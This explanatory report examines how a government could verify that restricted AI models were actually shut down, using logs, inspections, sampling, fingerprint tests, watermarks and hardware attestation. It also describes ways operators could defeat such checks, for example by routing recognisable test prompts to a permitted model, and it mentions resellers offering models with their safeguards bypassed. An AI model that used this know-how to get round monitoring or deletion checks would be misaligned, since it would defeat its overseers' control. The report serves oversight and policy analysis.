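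The results also depend on the number of users and the share who are foreign persons. If 80% of the million users were foreign persons, the same screen would let 8,000 of them through and wrongly block 4,000 other users. With 200 million users and the original 30% foreign share, it would let 600,000 foreign persons through and wrongly block 2.8 million other users.

An appeal process helps eligible users whom the screening wrongly blocked, but it also lets in more foreign persons. Suppose all 311,000 blocked users appeal, and reviewers readmit 90% of the eligible users and mistakenly admit 1% of the foreign persons. About 12,600 eligible users would regain access, but so would 2,970 foreign persons, nearly doubling the number of foreign persons who get through. In practice, fewer foreign persons would appeal, though those with the most to gain from the model would be the most likely to try.

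That points to a more serious weakness in the arithmetic, which is valid only if the 3,000 are a random selection. A student in Toronto who fails the check will probably use another chatbot. A military intelligence unit can try repeatedly, borrow an identity or pay an American to open the account. The screen could therefore stop 99% of foreign persons and still miss most of the people the government cares about. Screening would be much more useful for reducing ordinary foreign use than for stopping a few determined people.

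Even perfect screening would not control what users do with the model's replies. R Street Institute noted that an American could send a prompt and forward the answer to a foreigner, and that an identity check at login would not detect it.

### Resold and unauthorised access

Some people access a model through someone else's account. On 24 November 2026, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. They attributed the attacks' speed and low cost to automated hacking programs combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The effects ranged from outages to attackers taking over systems.

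If a reseller's account has passed a nationality check, everyone who buys access through it gets past the check too. Closing the account cuts them all off, but only until they find another seller.

The NCSC officials gave no figures and mentioned resellers together with open models, so their remarks can't be used to judge the size of this trade. The open models may matter more, since an attacker can run one without an account. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that such models were approaching the hacking abilities of those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that underground markets were selling AI hacking services and models with their safeguards bypassed.

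*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers exploited known weaknesses and that ordinary good security could have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen. The officials did not think the attackers had gained new methods. One of the hacking programs was reportedly behind an attack that compromised the European Commission in October, though Martin does not identify the model it used.

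Mythos Preview is a more specific case, although Anthropic has confirmed only part of it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that a small group gained access to the model through a contractor's systems in April, on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group had used the model continuously since then and still had access, but had not used it for cyberattacks.

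Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (quoted in Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). It did not confirm in that statement that the group had gained access. It had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

If the reports are right, the group gained access to the model on its first day, when few organisations were allowed to use it. Checking the nationality of Glasswing members would not have stopped the group, because it was not using a member's account. Closing the members' accounts might not have cut the group off either, but stopping the model on the servers would have.

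In a related scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company shutting down a dangerous model considers leaving it on for a few approved customers, but decides against this because attackers could break into those customers' accounts. That is a good argument for a full shutdown when the danger is severe, but a full shutdown of Mythos would also have taken the model away from the people using it to repair their own systems.

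## Checking compliance through records, inspections and samples

After 12 June, the Commerce Department could have asked Anthropic, the cloud platforms and their customers for several kinds of evidence that the two models were off. Some kinds are much harder to fake than others.

### From a public statement to an inspection

A public statement, such as Anthropic's announcement of 12 June, is the weakest evidence of compliance. Customers would have noticed within minutes if Fable 5 had gone on answering the public, but outsiders couldn't have noticed if a copy on a cloud platform's servers or one of Anthropic's internal tools had stayed on. The announcement gave no details about either.

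In a signed certification, a named officer tells the government what the company has done and risks a penalty if the statement is false. The certification should list the models, every route to them, the time each route closed, and everyone who holds a copy of the weights. An executive who would approve a vague press release might refuse to sign something this specific, so asking for a certification can expose an exaggerated claim. It won't catch an honest mistake, because the officer only knows what the engineers have told her.

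Access logs record which account called which model, when, and whether it got a reply. Billing logs record what the customer owes for each call. If an account was still getting replies at midnight, either log would disprove a claim that it lost access at 10 pm. Billing logs omit anyone who doesn't pay, which may include some early testers, and neither log covers somebody running a copied model on their own machines. The developer could also edit the logs before handing them over.

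Altering logs is riskier when another company holds matching records. Comparing the developer's logs with those of cloud platforms and customers would expose logs that one of them had altered or left incomplete, but it would miss any route to the model that none of them recorded.

Employees may know things that are in no log, such as that a research team left a copy of the weights on a spare server. Interviews and whistleblower reports can expose a false claim that all the paperwork supports, but only if somebody knows the truth and is willing to tell it. *Johnson in Committee* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Julie Johnson, reports that a Democratic member questioned Jeffrey Kessler at a House hearing on 14 July about the Bureau of Industry and Security's lack of protections for people who report export violations. An engineer on a work visa who reports a violation might lose her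 right to stay in the country as well as her job.

In an on-site inspection, officials watch engineers search the servers for the model's files and run the log queries, so the company can't alter the results first. This would expose a false claim that the company had deleted a copy or locked it away, but it would miss a copy kept at another site or restored the following week. Inspectors do have places to visit, because the model runs on machines in data centres and engineers control them from offices. R Street Institute therefore went too far when it argued that a hosted model has "no physical inventory, no storage facility, and no site to visit". However, inspectors can't count copies of a file by serial number, as they can with chips.

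This ranking is approximate. For hosted access, matching logs are probably better evidence than a visit, since every request passes through a server that can record it. For weights, a visit or an informant is likely to reveal more, because a stolen copy sends no traffic to the developer.

A full shutdown is also much easier to check than a ban on use by foreigners, because the logs should show no replies at all. If Anthropic had kept serving Americans, the logs would have contained millions of lawful replies, and an authority would have had to work out who received each one.

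### Matching three sets of records

Suppose a developer reports that it closed a model to everyone at 10 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The authority obtains the developer's list of revoked accounts, a cloud platform's traffic records and the customers' logs.

It first has to put them all on the same clock. Many computer logs use universal time, in which 10 pm Eastern is 2 am the next day, so a request stamped 1:30 am on 13 June came before the shutdown. It then has to match the names, because the developer may list a company, the platform an account number and the customer an individual employee. Five invented accounts illustrate what might turn up:

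| Account | Developer's list | Platform's traffic after 10 pm | Customer's log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Revoked | None | Errors, then another model | The shutdown worked |
| B | Revoked | 1,200 replies | Replies until Sunday | The platform missed a region |
| C | Not listed | 300 replies | No log | The developer did not know about the account |
| D | Revoked | 4,000 requests, all refused | Errors all weekend | A program kept retrying |
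| E | Revoked | None | Replies under the restricted model's name | Wrong label, or another route |

Account B disproves the developer's claim that the model was off for everyone. The June order allowed Americans in the United States to keep using the models, so Account B doesn't by itself prove a breach of an order like that one. Proving a breach would also require the customer's log, the only record that can show who was typing.

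The authority would miss account C if it asked the platform only about accounts on the developer's list. It should ask for records of every successful request to the model, whichever account sent it. Account D would look alarming in a count of all requests, but the platform refused every request that account sent, so the customer received nothing.

Account E needs further investigation. The customer's software may record the model it requested instead of the one that responded, in which case the log is wrong and the customer has done nothing wrong. Or the software may have switched to a direct connection with the developer, which the platform can't see. The developer's traffic records should show which explanation is correct.

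Comparing the traffic records with the platform's bills provides another test. The platform recorded 1,500 replies after the shutdown, 1,200 to B and 300 to C. If its bills for those hours correspond to 5,000 replies, some of the traffic records are missing.

### What 30 days of prompts can show

None of this requires reading anyone's prompts, although Fable 5 prompts are usually available for 30 days. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic or the cloud platform keeps prompts and replies for that long so that safety systems can detect misuse spread over many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. An export investigator could use the text to check whether a reply contained controlled technology, or whether an employee in Charlotte was running prompts for a colleague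 in Toronto.

Thirty days is short for a government inquiry. Text from the evening of the shutdown would normally have reached the 30-day limit on 12 July, two days before Kessler testified. Anthropic keeps text longer if a safety system has flagged it or the law requires it. The department can create such a legal duty. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 762*, companies must keep export records for five years and may not destroy a record once an agency has asked for it, even informally. A phone call might therefore have been enough to preserve the logs and prompts. But a prompt may not count as an export record, because it is unsettled whether a reply is an export, so an order should include its own instruction to preserve records.

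It is unclear whether the testers who kept Mythos Preview left any such text behind. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models under this policy as of November. The list begins with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and does not include Mythos Preview.

Keeping the text puts confidentiality at risk, since prompts can contain medical records or a law firm's client files. Anthropic's staff can't read retained conversations by default, and a tamper-proof log records every time a reviewer opens one. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that, despite these safeguards, financial, healthcare and legal firms had been unable to adopt the models and Microsoft had restricted its own internal use. In September, after talks with more than 100 business customers, Anthropic announced a system that stores the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls.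 Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable models with no data retention.

An investigator who wanted the text would then have to get it from the customer, who might be the one under investigation, and during the transition there might be no text to get. That seems acceptable if the investigator only needs to know whether a model is still running. A log of the account, the time, the model and whether the request succeeded would show this without including any of the prompt. Authorities could require companies to keep such logs for a year or more without requiring them to keep the text. They would have to specify this because "zero retention" can mean different things, and Willing advises buyers to ask whether it covers logs and metadata too.

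### How many organisations to inspect

A computer can search the records of every account, but inspectors can visit only some organisations. Suppose there are N organisations, k of them are still connected to the model, and the authority picks n at random to inspect. Its chance of finding at least one that is still connected is

1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n organisations out of N. The fraction is the share of possible samples that miss all k.

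Project Glasswing had about 200 members. If five were still connected and the authority inspected 40 members at random, the chance that all five were among the 160 it didn't inspect would be 160/200 × 159/199 × 158/198 × 157/197 × 156/196, or about 32%. The authority would therefore have about a 68% chance of finding at least one.

That may be less reassuring than it sounds, because if five members were still connected, inspectors would miss all of them about one time in three. Raising the chance of finding at least one to 95% would take 90 inspections. If only one member were still connected, 40 inspections would have a 20% chance of finding it. The formula also assumes that inspectors always recognise a live connection. If they overlooked one in five, the 68% chance would fall to about 58%.

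The authority can do better by choosing whom to visit. It might suspect 50 of the 200 members because they have foreign offices, several routes to the model or gaps in their logs. How much this helps depends on whether its suspicions are right:

| Where the five connected members are | 40 at random | 30 suspects and 10 others | 40 suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four suspects, one other | 68% | 98% | Over 99% |
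| Two suspects, three others | 68% | 87% | 96% |
| No suspects, five others | 68% | 30% | 0% |

Visiting only suspects works best when the suspicions are good but finds nothing when they are completely wrong. The mixed sample looks like the better choice because it does only slightly worse when the suspicions are good and still has some chance of finding violations when they are completely wrong. It also means that no member can be sure of avoiding a visit.

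Sampling works much less well for Fable 5, which had hundreds of millions of users. If one account in 10,000 were still connected, a random check of 1,000 accounts would have less than a 10% chance of finding any. A 95% chance would require checking about 30,000 accounts. At that size, the authority could reasonably have the platforms search all their records instead.

### Who could do the checking

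The Bureau of Industry and Security has strong powers on paper. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, the Commerce Secretary can demand records from anyone subject to the export control law, compel testimony, inspect controlled items and investigate abroad. The department can also set up companies for undercover work, which might help it buy access from an illicit reseller. The record-keeping duty covers anyone under US jurisdiction who takes part in an export as principal or agent, which probably includes a cloud platform if hosted access counts as an export. If a company refuses to cooperate, the bureau can issue a subpoena and ask a court to enforce it. The export control law also lets the government "require measures for compliance" (U.S. Code), so Lutnick could probably have demanded a certification and log retention in the June letter.

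The bureau has fewer people than it wants. In his written testimony for the July hearing, *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that enforcement officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle". He asked for their unit's budget to rise from $122 million to $301 million, its positions from 299 to 669 and its officials overseas from 25 to 65. In April, Lutnick had presented the extra money as a way to stop chips from reaching China, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Kessler's written testimony doesn't mention Anthropic.

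Even the present unit could probably inspect a sample of Glasswing members. If two inspectors spent a week at each organisation, 40 visits would take 80 person-weeks, or less than two years of one person's time. Inspectors who understand a cloud platform's logs may be harder to find. Kessler also requested $11.7 million and 38 positions in the licensing unit for engineers and other technical experts to support enforcement.

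The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more of that expertise. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, but says the center has only about $15 million in funding this year and nobody is legally required to listen to it. The center seems to have tested the restricted model days before the shutdown, but to have had little influence on the decision. Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026) says the administration's 2027 budget would raise the center's regular funding from $11 million to $28 million.

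It tests what models can do rather than auditing who has access to them. It could help the bureau identify which model produced a reply, while the bureau used its legal powers to get the records. Both are part of the Commerce Department, so Congress would not need to create a new agency.

The centre's independence is a bigger problem. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). A Republican senator had already urged the White House in June to let it publish its evaluations again (Office of Senator Ted Budd (2026)). Unpublished findings might satisfy officials but would give customers and foreign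 governments no reason to believe a shutdown was complete.

### Whether anyone checked the June shutdown

Neither the Commerce Department nor Anthropic has published any check of the June shutdown. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, but the news that the models were off came from Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government. The letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo contained 12 questions, none of them about whether anybody had verified the shutdown. At the July hearing, Kessler told members of Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". S&P Global's account of the hearing includes no question about how well the tool had worked.

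The closest thing to a public finding is in Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which let some organisations use Mythos 5 again. According to Axios, the department had evaluated the models' "diversion risks" and Lutnick had decided that appropriate safeguards were in place. His decision concerned restoring access and doesn't establish that everyone had lost it two weeks earlier.

Ordinary customers almost certainly lost access to the model, since Legion LegalTech would otherwise have had no reason to sue. There is much less public evidence that access also ended through less visible routes, such as copies in each cloud region, internal test systems and contractors' accounts.

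The department may have checked these privately. The U.S. Code requires it to keep enforcement information confidential unless the Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. But it must give that information to a congressional committee with jurisdiction if the chairman or the senior minority member asks. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained at the July hearing that officials were increasingly making policy through private letters to companies. He could have used this provision to ask what the department had done to check compliance with this letter.

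## Technical tests of whether a restricted model is still running

Certifications, logs and inspections all depend on what companies record or tell an official. Anyone who can send prompts to a service can also use its replies as evidence. However, the operator's software can attach any model name to a reply, and even a correct name may not identify the exact version. *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026) reports that the name "opus" in Anthropic's coding agent refers to whichever Opus version is current, and that the version changes without notice.

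Asking a model to identify itself is a weak test. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open models identity questions 500 times each. The replies gave the model's family and developer but no reliable details such as size. When given a hidden instruction to pose as Meta's Llama, the models usually gave that false identity.

### Comparing two sets of answers

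*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a better method, intended to let customers check whether a cloud service was running the Llama model it advertised. A model words its answer differently each time, so one reply proves little. Over hundreds of replies, though, each model shows characteristic patterns of wording that a statistical test can compare.

The tester first collects reference answers from a copy of the model known to be genuine. Gao and colleagues took 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages and had the model continue each one about ten times, for up to 50 tokens (words or parts of words). The tester then sends the same prompts to the suspect service with the same settings, which gives two sets of about 250 answers.

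To compare the piles, the tester takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the share of positions where both have the same token. The distance between the piles is

(average match within the reference pile) + (average match within the suspect pile) − 2 × (average match between the piles)

If one model wrote all the answers, they match about as often between the piles as within them, and the distance is close to zero. If answers instead matched at 24% of positions within each pile but at only 18% between them (invented figures), the distance would be 0.24 + 0.24 − (2 × 0.18) = 0.12.

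Chance alone produces some distance, so the tester has to find out how much. One way is to shuffle all the answers together, split them into two new groups, measure the distance again, and repeat this a thousand times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the two services differ. Even if they don't, the test has about a 5% chance of finding a difference. The tester has to choose this false-alarm rate before looking at the results.

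The test typically caught a compressed or watermarked version of a model 77% of the time, using about ten answers per prompt. It caught every swap between models except those between some Llama models. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services, at less than $1 per audit, and 11 failed.

### Looking for a model that should be gone

The customer in Gao's paper worries that a service is running something cheaper than it advertises. After a shutdown, the authority has the opposite worry, for example that a service advertised as Opus 4.8 is really running Fable 5. Opus 4.8 stayed on sale in June, so the authority can compare the service against it. If the authority finds a difference, it knows only that something about the service doesn't match the reference model.

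Comparing the service with Fable 5 alone would be worse, because a test that finds no difference doesn't prove that the two models are the same. A small enough test will find no difference between almost any two models. The authority therefore needs a method that picks the most likely model from several candidates.

In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) describe a test they built called IRIS. The tester asks for random numbers or short random strings. Language models are bad at producing these, and their answers are biased in ways that differ between models. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models for a random number between 1 and 100. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, and Qwen3-Max, a Chinese model, chose 42 all 30 times.

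IRIS learns these habits from the genuine model and from a list of likely substitutes. It sets the number of questions and the pass mark before the tester queries the suspect service, so the tester can't keep asking questions until they get the result they want. On a set of related Qwen models, it ranked a substitute as more suspicious than the genuine model 99% of the time.

It can also estimate how many requests go to another model. Let a be the share of the declared model's answers that look unusual, q the same share for the other model, and f the share in the suspect service's answers. The estimate is

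(f − a) / (q − a)

If, to use invented figures again, 2% of Opus 4.8's answers look unusual, 62% of Fable 5's do, and 20% of the suspect service's do, then about (20 − 2)/(62 − 2), or 30%, of the service's requests are going to Fable 5. IRIS detected mixtures of that size 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of tests, though only for pairs of models it could already distinguish fairly well. Mixtures with a smaller share of the second model are harder to detect. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, Gao's test did no better than chance when a compressed version of the model answered 20% of requests.

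### Telling close relatives apart

All the models in the June case were Claude models, so results for unrelated models make testing look easier than it would be. Two studies from October 2026 show the difficulty better.

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) trains software to identify which model wrote a single answer. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) looks for occasional answers from a model other than the one the service declares. It uses the declared model's weights to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Honest services run the same model with different settings, which shifts the scores of the whole batch, so the test corrects for that shift and then counts the answers that still look very surprising.

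| Test | Models to tell apart | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B | 250 answers from each | Noticed the difference 76% of the time |
| Modarres and colleagues | Six pairs of Llama models | One answer | Named the right model 61% to 72% of the time, against 50% for guessing |
| Mei and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B and its previous release, which wrote 10% of the answers | 200 answers | Caught 33% to 69% of cases in three set-ups and none in a fourth |

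Combining many answers can identify a model more reliably than using just one. Modarres and colleagues' software correctly identified which of two successive Llama releases of the same size had written a single answer 66% of the time. If its errors were independent, a majority vote over 25 answers would be right about 95% of the time. But the software could barely distinguish some slightly different fine-tuned versions of one model. If it were right only 51% of the time on single answers, reaching 95% accuracy would take nearly 7,000 answers.

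Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so their answers to harmless prompts should show the same patterns, and a test that compares those answers would probably not tell the two products apart. Prompts about hacking should tell them apart, because Fable 5's safeguards pass many of these prompts to Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 answers them itself. An authority would want to use harmless prompts to detect the shared model and hacking prompts to find out which safeguards are on. Harmless prompts would have been enough for the order of 12 June, because it named both products. Telling them apart mattered after 26 June, because approved organisations could use Mythos 5 again while Fable 5 still needed a licence.

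The same safeguards can put another model's replies among the reference answers. A collection of Fable 5's replies to security questions may include many from Opus 4.8. The tester can discard those only if the person who saved them also saved Anthropic's notices of the switch between models.

Mythos Preview would have been the hardest case. Cisco could lawfully keep it, so a test there would have had to distinguish Mythos Preview from its successor, Mythos 5. Nobody seems to have published such a test for the Mythos models. Judging by the Llama and Qwen results, a few hundred answers would probably be enough if one model wrote them all, but they might not be enough if Mythos 5 answered only one request in ten.

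Results for Claude also need particular caution, because when Bruckner tried to assign 165 models to their families from one-word answers, he placed only about 58% of the Claude models correctly. The whole survey cost only about $34, but a check using about 240 questions still wrongly rejects or accepts a model nearly 10% of the time. He also left out models that always reason before they answer, and a frontier model could be one of them.

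### Honest services that fail

Two companies can serve the same model and still produce different answers, because they compress it differently or use different software. IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that were supposedly serving the same model. Amazon Bedrock was among the services with the most failures in Gao's audit, but that alone doesn't show that Amazon had swapped the models. A test that compares Bedrock with reference answers from Anthropic's own platform might therefore raise a false alarm.

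Mei and colleagues did much better on this point, with a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% across 26 ordinary honest services. But when a service added its own instructions to every prompt, their test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with longer ones. Most business software adds such instructions, as the claims software in Chicago does. An authority testing through such a product would first need the vendor to hand over those instructions.

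When the authority tests many services, even a modest false-alarm rate can produce more wrong flags than correct ones. Suppose it tests 200 services, five of which are still running the restricted model, and its test catches 70% of real cases with a 5% false-alarm rate. It should expect three or four correct flags and about ten wrong ones. Testing the flagged services again would leave two or three correct flags and, on average, less than one wrong one, if the false alarms were random. If unusual settings caused them, the same compliant services would be flagged again. A flag therefore justifies asking for a service's logs but is weak grounds for a fine.

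A test that works well in development may also fail on new models. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a fingerprint based on how many tokens a service counts in each prompt. It worked perfectly on the models used to develop it, but recognised only half of the related pairs it could assess in a fresh set. The study recommends fixing thresholds in advance and reporting "could not tell" separately from "different". An authority should do the same, because a company will want to present "could not tell" as proof that it isn't running the restricted model.

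### Services built to pass

An operator can easily hide a restricted model by giving it only to chosen customers, so that a stranger's prompts never reach it. It could also recognise well-known test questions and send them to a permitted model, as Cai and colleagues describe for ordinary fraud. Random everyday questions are harder to recognise, but they don't help if the tester's account has no access to the restricted model. To test a private arrangement like Project Glasswing, the authority would need a member's login.

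Resellers may claim to offer a restricted model while supplying a different one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 services from three unofficial sellers of well-known models, and 11 failed the fingerprint check. Two services sold as GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open Chinese model. So a reseller offering "Mythos 5" a week after the shutdown might have been cheating its customers rather than breaking the order. In a trial on models whose identities were known, the fingerprinting tool was right 96% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions, while Gao's test missed nearly 19%.

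### Reference answers from three days in June

Fable 5 was on sale for only three days before the shutdown, so any independent reference answers had to be collected then or during testing before the launch. Customers had saved replies, but Gao's method requires asking the same question ten times, which few people do. Mei and colleagues' method works without saved answers but requires the model's weights, which outsiders don't have.

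The government was better placed than most to get reference answers. Anthropic reported on 30 June that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had tested both the old and the new safeguards, so they evidently had access to Fable 5. They could have stored a few thousand plain answers at almost no cost, though there is no public sign that they did. The department could also have asked Anthropic to run the model again for American officials, which the order didn't forbid, but the reference answers would then have come from the company under investigation.

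Anthropic has since promised the government expanded access to major models before their release. Whoever receives this access should routinely collect reference answers from each version and each set of safeguards, and keep the prompts secret. The authority would also have to refresh the answers whenever the developer updates the model.

### Marks and evidence from the machines

These tests measure a model's fingerprint, the habits that come from the model itself. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes this from a watermark, which someone adds deliberately. In August Anthropic announced a watermark for future Claude models, with older ones to follow. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a secret key guides choices between equally good words, so anyone with the key can later check for the pattern. The watermark works poorly on short texts and code, and a complete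 rewrite removes it.

The watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved, so it can't distinguish Fable 5 from Opus 4.8. A different key for each model might distinguish them, and an authority could ask the developer for that. The authority would have to trust the developer to use the right key.

Secure hardware gives stronger evidence through a process called attestation. The chip maker builds a secret key into each chip. When a server loads a model inside the chip's protected area, the hardware can compute a hash and use the key to sign it. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one weight. An outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved model's. Attestation requires the developer to supply the correct hash, the operator to run suitable hardware, and everyone to trust the chip maker. Cai and colleagues add that the software around the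 model should be open, so that outsiders know what the hash covers.

Nvidia already sells chips with this feature. Cai and colleagues tested it on one chip, where it cut tokens per second by 3% under heavy load and 15% with a single user, and increased the wait for the first token by 9% to 16%. They used a small model, and the results could differ for a frontier model spread over many chips. They thought the main obstacle was persuading providers to adopt it.

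Another test, which takes fewer resources, is to rerun a sample of logged requests. An authority picks the sample, and a checker with the approved model's weights runs the requests again. If a reply is logged as coming from Opus 4.8 but another model wrote it, the results shouldn't match. Mei and colleagues cite several methods that allow for the small numerical differences between machines. All of them need the provider's cooperation, and the checker needs the original prompts, which a customer with no data retention won't have. A full mathematical proof of each reply would remove the need for trust, but it is far too slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model.

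Signed logs are the most mature option and need no special chips. The server signs each entry and includes a hash of the one before, and an outside party regularly stores the latest hash. If anyone later deletes or changes an entry, the hashes no longer match. Signed logs can't stop a server from leaving a request out, but attestation can help by showing that the server runs software that records every request.

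None of this covers a machine the authority doesn't know about. An operator can prove that a thousand servers run only Opus 4.8 while another server in a different building runs Fable 5. Proposals for verifying limits on AI computing would address this with registers of advanced chips, inspections of data centres, and chips that report their location or keep a record of their work. Chip makers would have to build in secure identities and firmware, and owners would have to let inspectors in. Much of this is still only proposed. The proposals also focus mainly on large training runs, which use thousands of chips for weeks, whereas a few people using a finished model need far fewer.

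### Why no test can prove deletion

The tests described here cannot show whether a company ordered to delete a model has deleted every copy. If the company kept one copy on a disk in a bank vault, its service would still stop answering, its servers would still pass attestation, and its logs would still be complete. An authority would get the same results from a company that had deleted everything.

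Copying a file leaves no trace on other machines, and a copy that nobody runs produces no replies to test. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues warn that even when a live service passes a check in one period, this doesn't establish what happens in the next.

Inspectors can identify a copy of a restricted model fairly easily once somebody has led them to the file. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that fingerprinting with access to a model's weights is far more reliable than working from its replies. *TokenPrint* (2026), for example, reads the model's intermediate calculations and needs only one run per test prompt.

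Derivative models make the search harder still, because a test for the original may identify them as a different model. Bruckner found that an Nvidia model built from Llama 3.3 gave answers closer to the Qwen family's than to any Llama model's. Modarres and colleagues could tell three distilled models from their teachers between 75% and nearly 100% of the time. Such differences are useful for studying fingerprints, but they make descendants of a banned model harder to find.

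A developer could come closest to provable deletion by keeping the weights encrypted from the start, with the key inside secure hardware that releases it only to approved servers. Destroying the key would then make every encrypted copy useless, including any the developer had lost track of. The authority would still have to trust that nobody had saved an unencrypted copy or a second key.

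## Lists of approved users and continuing commitments

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic switch Mythos 5 back on for a list of named organisations, so an investigator who found the model running also had to know who was using it. Four days later the department dropped its licence requirement in return for promises from Anthropic.

### The letter of 26 June

Lutnick sent the letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, who had met him and other officials in the preceding days. The attached Annex A named the "trusted partners" that could have access to Mythos 5. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), they were more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Project Glasswing had about twice as many members earlier in June. Anthropic described the approved group as "a small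 group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" in a statement quoted in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

The letter lifted the licence requirement for these organisations and their foreign employees. American staff in the United States had never needed a licence, whether or not their employer was listed. But Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to listed organisations, so the list also determined which Americans could use it. Anthropic probably felt it had little choice, since it couldn't quickly check nationalities at unlisted organisations and was still negotiating over Fable 5.

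Axios reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". His other requirements remained "in effect until further notice", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Fable 5 therefore remained unavailable, although it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. That makes sense if the department was relying mainly on who the users were, because officials could review a list of 100 institutions but not hundreds of millions of account holders.

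### What Anthropic promised on 30 June

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in his next letter. Sobhan (2026) writes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, which saw the letter, report that the department could reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

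Anthropic published more detailed promises the same day. Before releasing a model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give designated government partners early access to the model and its safeguards, and its staff will help them test both. It will also notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, show them its threat reports before publication, and provide computing power for government testing and research.

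The government can easily check some of these commitments, since its testers know whether they have received a model. But they can't know about malicious activity that Anthropic failed to report. With hundreds of millions of users, somebody probably tries to misuse Fable 5 every hour, and public accounts of the letter give no deadline or threshold of seriousness for reporting, so Anthropic has to decide what is worth reporting. The promise to detect risks "proactively" is even vaguer, and it is hard to say what would break it.

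The penalty is also a blunt one. If Anthropic reported an incident a week late, the department could reimpose the licence requirement, and every customer might lose the model again. Officials would hesitate to do that over a small failure, which weakens the threat. The phrase "should circumstances change" causes the opposite problem for Anthropic, because it could keep every promise and still face new controls. (A new licence requirement would also depend on the same disputed reading of export law as the first.)

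Including future models helps with the naming problem that left Mythos Preview outside the June order, because these promises cover Anthropic's next model whatever it is called.

The list of approved Mythos 5 users remained in place after 30 June, although nobody needed a licence any longer. Anthropic did not offer the model to all its former users, but said it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to other Glasswing members, American and foreign. On 9 July, Quartz (2026) still described the model as restricted, and the EU's cybersecurity agency did not get access until September.

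### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, accepted a similar list without a licence requirement. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small set of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' source said officials stepped in because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June, and Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

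OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month and thought it might have to stagger the release. It did not expect the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The preview opened on 26 June to around 20 companies. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that approved organisations could also get versions with relaxed safeguards. Quartz (2026) names Amazon's Bedrock as one route to the model, so Amazon presumably also had to know who was on the approved list.

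OpenAI wrote only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean that it told officials the names. But according to Quartz, Altman told employees that the government was approving access one customer at a time. His account is probably more accurate, since he was explaining to his own staff why they couldn't launch as planned.

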